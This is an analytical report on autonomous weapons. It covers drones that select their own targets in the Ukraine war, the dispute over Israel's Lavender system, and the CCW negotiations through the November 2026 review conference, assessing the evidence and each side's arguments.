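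The second case became public only in June 2026. Around mid-2024, Ukrainian forces near the town of Chasiv Yar reportedly tested drones that killed Russian soldiers without human oversight once in "Terminator mode". Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the account as unconfirmed. If true, it would contradict Bondar's finding in early 2025 that people still made every decision to engage, though she could easily have missed a small secret test.

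Fedorov himself described another case, telling Kramer that Ukraine had tested a drone that chooses its own targets, with no radio connection to a pilot, in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea. The drone was not yet in mass production, and no one has reported deaths from these strikes. His account is the firmest evidence that an army has used machine target selection in offensive strikes in this war, because he had until recently run the ministry, though he gave few details and was keen on the technology.

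The best-documented deaths occurred in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, when Russian drones hit a petrol station and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Ukrainian officials and forensic investigators concluded that the drone responsible had selected its own final target. It had a camera but no antenna, and it flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Its computer held pictures of the terrain for navigation. The investigators said its code showed what kinds of object it had been trained to recognise and attack. They believe an operator sends such a drone to a place, for example a petrol station, where it searches for a target such as propane tanks.

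The missing antenna shows that nobody was flying the drone at the end, but a simple missile also flies without a link, so the claim that the drone selected its own target rests mainly on its code. Investigators could read the code only because the Russians had left it unencrypted. Ukrainian makers encrypt theirs to stop the enemy copying it, so a similar inquiry into a Ukrainian drone would be much harder. All the findings come from one side in the war. Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but Meduza notes that the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article.

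Zaporizhzhia is a poor example of the failure that Sharkey feared, even if the investigators are fully right. By their account, a person chose to send the drone to a petrol station in a city, and the software may have found exactly what its programmers wanted. That person's decision probably mattered more to the three deaths than the software's choice of target. The drone counts as autonomous under the ICRC's definition because it selected the object it struck, but it was arguably semi-autonomous under the American directive because an operator had picked the site.

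### Supervision and approval

The prediction that armed forces would prefer supervised weapons to fully autonomous ones matches their stated preferences. Ukrainian officers told Bondar that they hoped to automate every step up to the decision to attack and leave that decision to people. Fedorov wanted to go further, towards "autonomous drones fighting autonomous drones", but generals who thought his ideas fanciful resisted.

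With terminal guidance, however, the pilot usually loses the chance to stop an attack. Once jamming has cut the link, the pilot can neither see the target nor call the drone back, even if a child walks into view. The pilot therefore cannot feasibly call off an unlawful attack over the last few hundred metres, as the rule of precautions would otherwise require. This period lasts only seconds for a fast drone, and an artillery crew cannot recall a shell either. But in most of these weapons, the remaining human control consists of choosing the target beforehand, which is weaker control than the word "supervised" suggests.

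The 2014 report barely considered target recommendation, which raises the opposite difficulty. A person approves each attack, so the ICRC's definition does not apply and the arrangement ranks at one of the higher levels of control on Sharkey's scale, but the important question is how much thought the person gives each approval.

The best-known dispute is over Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, a system that rated how likely individual Palestinians were to be militants. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told him that early in the war Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that the target was a man. They also said the army knew the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000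 would have been marked by mistake.

The Israeli army rejected this account. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. According to the army, such tools only assist analysts, who must independently check that each target is lawful, and commanders assess the expected civilian harm for each strike. The two accounts directly conflict on what Lavender is for. They may conflict less on the checks, since the army described its rules and the officers described what they said happened under pressure. Only the records of individual strikes could settle the dispute, and the army has not released them.

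Armies want such software because sensors now produce more material than staff can review. Ukraine uses programs to sift drone footage, intercepted messages and group chats, and AI has replaced 99% of the human labour in some of the sound and text analysis, according to CSIS. Ifri expects command centres that assign targets to drones, ground robots and artillery within seconds. A person could still fire the weapons, but the automation bias that the ICRC report described in Patriot crews would be at least as great a danger there, with many more targets and perhaps no incoming missile to justify such quick decisions.

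### Reasoning, judgement and testing

In its highlights, the ICRC said it was unlikely that software would be able to make the judgements required by international humanitarian law in the foreseeable future. Ludovic Righetti thought it was also unlikely that machines would reason as well as people in that time. His view of general reasoning is now out of date. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

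Little of this reasoning happens on board the weapons. The strongest models run in data centres, which a drone cannot reach once it has lost its link. The drone itself carries a small vision model that recognises the outlines of vehicles or fuel tanks. A headquarters could use a large model to assess proportionality, but there is no good public evidence that any system can judge it in combat. It is hard to say what would count as evidence, because experienced military lawyers may disagree about whether a given number of civilian deaths is excessive, which leaves testers without an agreed correct answer. As Marco Sassòli said, the machine would also need current knowledge of the commander's plans.

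Recognition of surrender should be easier to test, since raised hands and white cloth are at least visible. It has also become more urgent. A captured Russian soldier quoted by Bondar said he saw only drones, and no Ukrainian soldiers, until he surrendered. A pilot watching through the camera can recognise a surrendering soldier and spare him. No army has publicly shown that software can do so reliably among smoke, wounds and feigned surrenders. Terminal guidance software may not check for surrender at all, so if a soldier drops his rifle after the drone has locked on and lost its link, the system may not detect it.

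States have still not agreed on a standard way to test such weapons, a gap that the report identified in 2014 and that the way the software now develops has widened. Recognition models need constant retraining on fresh data as the enemy changes its camouflage, so a test result may apply to a version no longer in use. The same module may go into a quadcopter, a long-range drone or a gun turret, where its sensors will view their surroundings from a different height and at a different speed. Ukraine has been bringing these modules into line with NATO standards for cataloguing equipment, but the purpose is to speed up purchasing.

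Much of the testing takes place in combat. Fedorov described the strikes in Crimea as tests. Ukraine says that Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia, a city of several hundred thousand people, since May 2026, two months before the deaths at the petrol station.

### Wider uses

The last expectation was that weapons built for narrow uses would come to be used more widely. The Harpy searches for enemy radar signals, and civilians do not operate radars in the same way, so its choice of target is fairly safe. Newer loitering munitions search for shapes in a camera image and can be set to find almost anything. According to the UN panel, weapons of that sort pursued retreating troops in Libya. If the Ukrainian findings are correct, they also searched a civilian site in the city of Zaporizhzhia.

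This is a wider use, but it only partly fits the process Christof Heyns described, in which users take a weapon beyond its specified limits. Neither Russia nor Ukraine has published limits for its drones, so an outsider cannot tell when someone exceeds them. Much of the drift seems to have happened in the design instead. Engineers first gave drones software to hold on to a target that a pilot had marked. The same camera, chip and recognition model can also find the target, so removing the pilot's mark largely means changing the software and the orders. Fedorov has already described a further use to Kramer, in which sensors, drones and machine guns on automatic turrets could replace most of the infantry at the front. That would bring the sentry gun, which in 2014 stood at a fixed post on a guarded border, into active combat.

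## How the CCW talks went, 2014 to 2026

Nobody at the ICRC's 2014 meeting doubted that IHL governs autonomous weapons or that states must review them before use. Participants disagreed about whether these rules were enough, and the same disagreement has continued in the CCW talks since.

### The disputes of 2014

Some participants thought existing law was sufficient. On this view, a commander already breaks the rule of distinction by sending a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians into a crowded town, so a new treaty would add little. Others wanted new law because the existing rules set conditions for a lawful attack but do not specify how much of the decision a person has to make.

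Supporters of new law disagreed on what it should contain. Some favoured an explicit ban on autonomous weapons, and others a rule that would require meaningful human control and define it. A ban is simpler, but under the ICRC's definition it would cover the Phalanx gun. A rule on control could allow such guns, but its drafters would have to decide what makes control meaningful. Participants recognised that human control mattered but were much less clear about what it consisted of.

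They also disagreed about whether these weapons create an accountability gap. Courts convict people of war crimes mostly for what they intended or knew. Suppose a weapon mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle, though the commander believed it was reliable and the programmer never meant it to hit a bus. Some participants feared that no one would be criminally responsible, since a court can't try a machine. Others replied that a person always decides to deploy the weapon. That reply is strong if the commander knew the weapon was unreliable, but weak if nobody could have foreseen the failure. The state would still be responsible under international law, but that leads to reparations rather than a criminal trial.

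The ethical dispute was about dignity. Some participants argued that the manner of killing matters even when the target is lawful, and that respect for human dignity requires a human to decide to take a life. This argument doesn't depend on the state of technology, so it would still apply if Ronald Arkin's machines one day complied with the law better than soldiers do. The difficulty is that artillery shells and mines also kill people whom nobody individually chose.

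The ICRC's summary recorded these positions without predicting which would prevail, and it forecast no outcome for the CCW talks.

### The meeting of May 2014

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014. The ICRC presented the highlights of its own meeting and then put six questions to the delegates, which appear in ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2014):

1. Which weapons should the talks cover?
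2. What is meaningful human control, and is the required level the same in all circumstances?
3. What can states learn from autonomy in weapons already in service? The ICRC suggested that they share their legal reviews.
4. How can anyone be sure that a weapon will comply with IHL if greater autonomy makes it less predictable?
5. Are autonomous weapons necessary if armed forces could do the same tasks by remote control?
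6. Are they morally acceptable?

The ICRC said that the concerns extended to weapons built with current technology, and that there was "deep discomfort" with the idea of placing force beyond human control. It did not ask for a ban or a treaty.

The delegates could not settle any of this because their mandate was only to discuss the subject. They held two more informal meetings, in 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

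### From discussion to a draft

The CCW's members hold a review conference about every five years. At the fifth, in December 2016, they set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a formal body open to all of them. It first met in November 2017. The talks now had a permanent forum that could adopt recommendations, but they had no agreed goal.

In 2019 the GGE agreed on 11 guiding principles, and the CCW's members endorsed them that November. The principles affirm that IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them and that states should keep the weapons within a responsible chain of human command. The principles reject blaming a machine, but do not explain which person is to blame when a failure is unforeseeable. They also created no new obligations and did not adopt the standard of meaningful human control. After one session, the disarmament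 group Reaching Critical Will, which favours a treaty, complained in *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures* that the two countries had objected even to naming human control as a critical issue.

At the Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, many states wanted to start negotiating a treaty. The conference instead gave the GGE ten more days of meetings, in 2022, to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". In 2023 the members gave the group a more definite task, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" by the end of 2026 (mandate reprinted in UN 2025). This mandate required a text but left open whether it would become law.

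In the same period the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote, also took up autonomous weapons. It adopted its first resolution on them in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. A second resolution passed a year later by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, and led to consultations in New York in May 2025. The consultations let countries outside the CCW, which has 128 parties, give their views. The resolutions created no rules for weapons and could not instruct the GGE, but few states were prepared to vote against them. Russia was one that did, and the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), which explained the country's vote that year, called the resolution's goal unacceptable.

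### The ICRC's move to binding rules

By May 2021 the ICRC had answered several of its own questions and recommended that states adopt new, legally binding rules. It proposed banning two kinds of autonomous weapon and limiting the rest.

The first ban would apply to unpredictable weapons, meaning those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC proposed it in response to the 2014 question about compliance, since a commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will do cannot judge whether the attack will be lawful. The second ban, which responded to the question about ethics, would apply to weapons that people design or use to target human beings. A sentry gun that fires on intruders by itself would be illegal, but the Phalanx would not, because it fires at missiles.

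For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC wanted limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of operation, and on the situations of use, for example by allowing a weapon only where no civilians are present. A person would also have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time. These limits turn "meaningful human control" into conditions that a lawyer could check. If a weapon may attack only radars, within 5 km and for 20 minutes, its user has a fairly good idea of what it will hit.

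In October 2023 the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, jointly appealed to states to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. The deadline matched the end of the GGE's mandate but was not binding on states.

### The agreed elements of September 2026

The GGE's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, developed a "rolling text" that he revised from session to session. Support for using it as a basis for negotiations grew from 42 states in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, a monitoring project with ties to the treaty campaign. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted its final report by consensus, so the United States and Russia accepted it too.

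The fullest account of the report's contents is 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news article that draws on the UN documents. The group described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening. The description excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the timing, so drones with terminal guidance would probably fall outside it.

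States should, among other agreed measures, operate the weapons under responsible human command, set suitable limits on targets, duration, area and scale, make it possible to deactivate the weapons where feasible, and guard against biased data and automation bias. These measures are similar to the ICRC's 2021 proposals for weapons that it would not ban.

The group did not agree on the bans. In a working paper for the final session, the ICRC (2026) called the elements a strong and sufficient basis for negotiations but asked for a prohibition on targeting people with autonomous weapons. It also wanted to limit the weapons' targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, which would rule out a petrol station even if the enemy's trucks filled up there. According to the Japanese article, the ICRC later noted that a ban on unpredictable weapons was left out of the final text despite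 wide support.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The GGE's mandate was about to run out when the Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, so its members had to decide what the group would do next, if anything. They considered three proposals, and their decision included something from each side.

| Proposal or decision | What the GGE would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
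|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft by the 2027 annual meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Compromise text before the conference | A new protocol | Draft by the 2028 annual meeting | 15 a year |
| Adopted mandate | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 a year |

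The United States set out its case in a working paper of 4 November, which Newsweek reporter Joe Edwards quoted at length in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (2026). According to Edwards, the United States argued that states could adopt and update non-binding rules faster as technology changed, and that such rules would avoid a separate legal regime for the countries that ratified a treaty. It also argued that no one had shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomy, used well, can reduce the risk to civilians. Arkin made a version of that last argument in 2014. The point about speed is fair, since ratification can take years, but governments can also drop non-binding rules as quickly as they adopt them.

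Russia's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said it was "premature" to argue that the time had come for restrictions or bans, according to EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026).

Most states wanted to negotiate. Halfway through the week, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states supporting a binding instrument. If all 98 were parties to the convention, they made up more than three quarters of its membership. The coalition has an interest in a high number, but the ICRC also spoke of an overwhelming majority.

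Magnus Løvold gives the most detailed account of the drafting in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). He works for Lex International, a fund that supports humanitarian disarmament, and thinks the result was a failure. According to him, the compromise text had majority backing early in the week, but by Thursday evening all its operative parts were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. Someone had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments".

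On Friday afternoon a new draft suggested a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone in the room seemed to understand. The majority made a series of concessions during the night. The framework protocol became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument with binding and non-binding "elements". At about 2 a.m. the draft was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", although the convention's full title begins with nearly the same words as the second phrase. By 3:30 the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions".

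Those sessions took place behind closed doors, and the conference's final document names no country as the objector. But Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) reports that the Guardian also attributed the collapse to Russian objections, and this fits Zakharova's public statement. The American role is less clear. The United States had argued openly against a binding treaty, but in Løvold's account of the last hours, only Russia refused particular words.

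Under the adopted mandate, the GGE is to work out an instrument by consensus. The members have not decided in advance what kind of instrument it will be. The GGE will examine how IHL applies to autonomous weapons, what would help states comply, and whether the law needs codifying and developing. In its report to the 2028 annual meeting, it must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol.

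The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward, while Stop Killer Robots called it the lowest common denominator (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The new mandate does go further than the 2023 one, because it covers the instrument itself and not only its elements. But members also chose the verb "elaborate" in 2021, when they likewise could not agree to negotiate. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for negotiations.

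### How the consensus rule shaped the result

The consensus rule lets any one state block a decision, which affects how each side bargains. Without a decision in November, the GGE would have had no mandate for 2027. That would have mattered little to Russia, which thought rules were premature, but the majority would have lost the only forum where the major military powers were discussing a text. The majority kept conceding because each weaker draft was still better for them than no mandate, and this gave Russia little reason to stop asking for concessions.

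The rule also covers procedure. In November 2024 Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure without restrictions on observers, so the annual meeting was informal (Varella 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). The 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will. At the 2026 conference the members never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

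The GGE must also adopt its 2028 report by consensus. A recommendation for a binding protocol will therefore need the agreement of Russia and the United States, even though a CCW protocol binds only the states that join it.

### Staying in the CCW or leaving it

The main argument for keeping the talks in the CCW is that the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all belong to it, and a treaty without them might leave the most advanced weapons untouched. Japan has put this in terms of its own security. In 2024 its government said it wanted "effective rules", not legally binding ones, and wanted all states with advanced technology to take part. If Japan joined a treaty that China, Russia and North Korea stayed out of, it would accept limits that its neighbours did not.

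The forum also has expertise. In a 2024 submission to the UN, the United States pointed out that GGE delegations routinely include people with military, technical and legal experience. In its *Working paper* (2025), the United Kingdom called the convention a vital forum but complained that members had confined that year's meeting to administrative matters. The CCW has also banned a weapon before any army had used it in war, through its 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which 111 states had joined by May 2026.

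The blinding laser ban is an encouraging but old precedent. Members have not banned another type of weapon since, although they agreed in 2003 on a protocol about clearing unexploded munitions. Blinding lasers were also easier to give up, because armies had not come to depend on them as Russia and Ukraine now depend on drones.

The argument for negotiating outside the CCW starts with two treaties that states made after the CCW had disappointed them. Canada led the talks that produced the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, and Norway led those that produced the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Neither process gave opponents a veto. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, but the mine ban still seems to have influenced some states that did not join, and American forces hardly used such mines for decades. States could also go through the UN General Assembly, which can open treaty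 negotiations by majority vote.

Recent votes in the UN General Assembly suggest strong support for negotiations, but perhaps not for holding them outside the CCW. On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, which had voted for the first resolution in 2023, voted against this one, as did Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. China abstained. The resolution urged the CCW's members to move to negotiations, and a government that voted for it might not join a separate treaty process that its main allies and rivals boycotted.

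The mine treaty has also become a weaker example. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave it because they saw a threat from Russia, which borders all five and had never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons could come under the same pressure. Breaches would also be harder to prove, because investigators can find a mine in the ground but, as the Zaporizhzhia inquiry showed, cannot easily tell how a drone's target was chosen.

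A group of states could begin drafting a treaty while the GGE continues its work. Russia and the United States might then have a reason to compromise that they lacked in November, because a treaty could be made without them. The GGE next meets from 1 to 5 March 2027.
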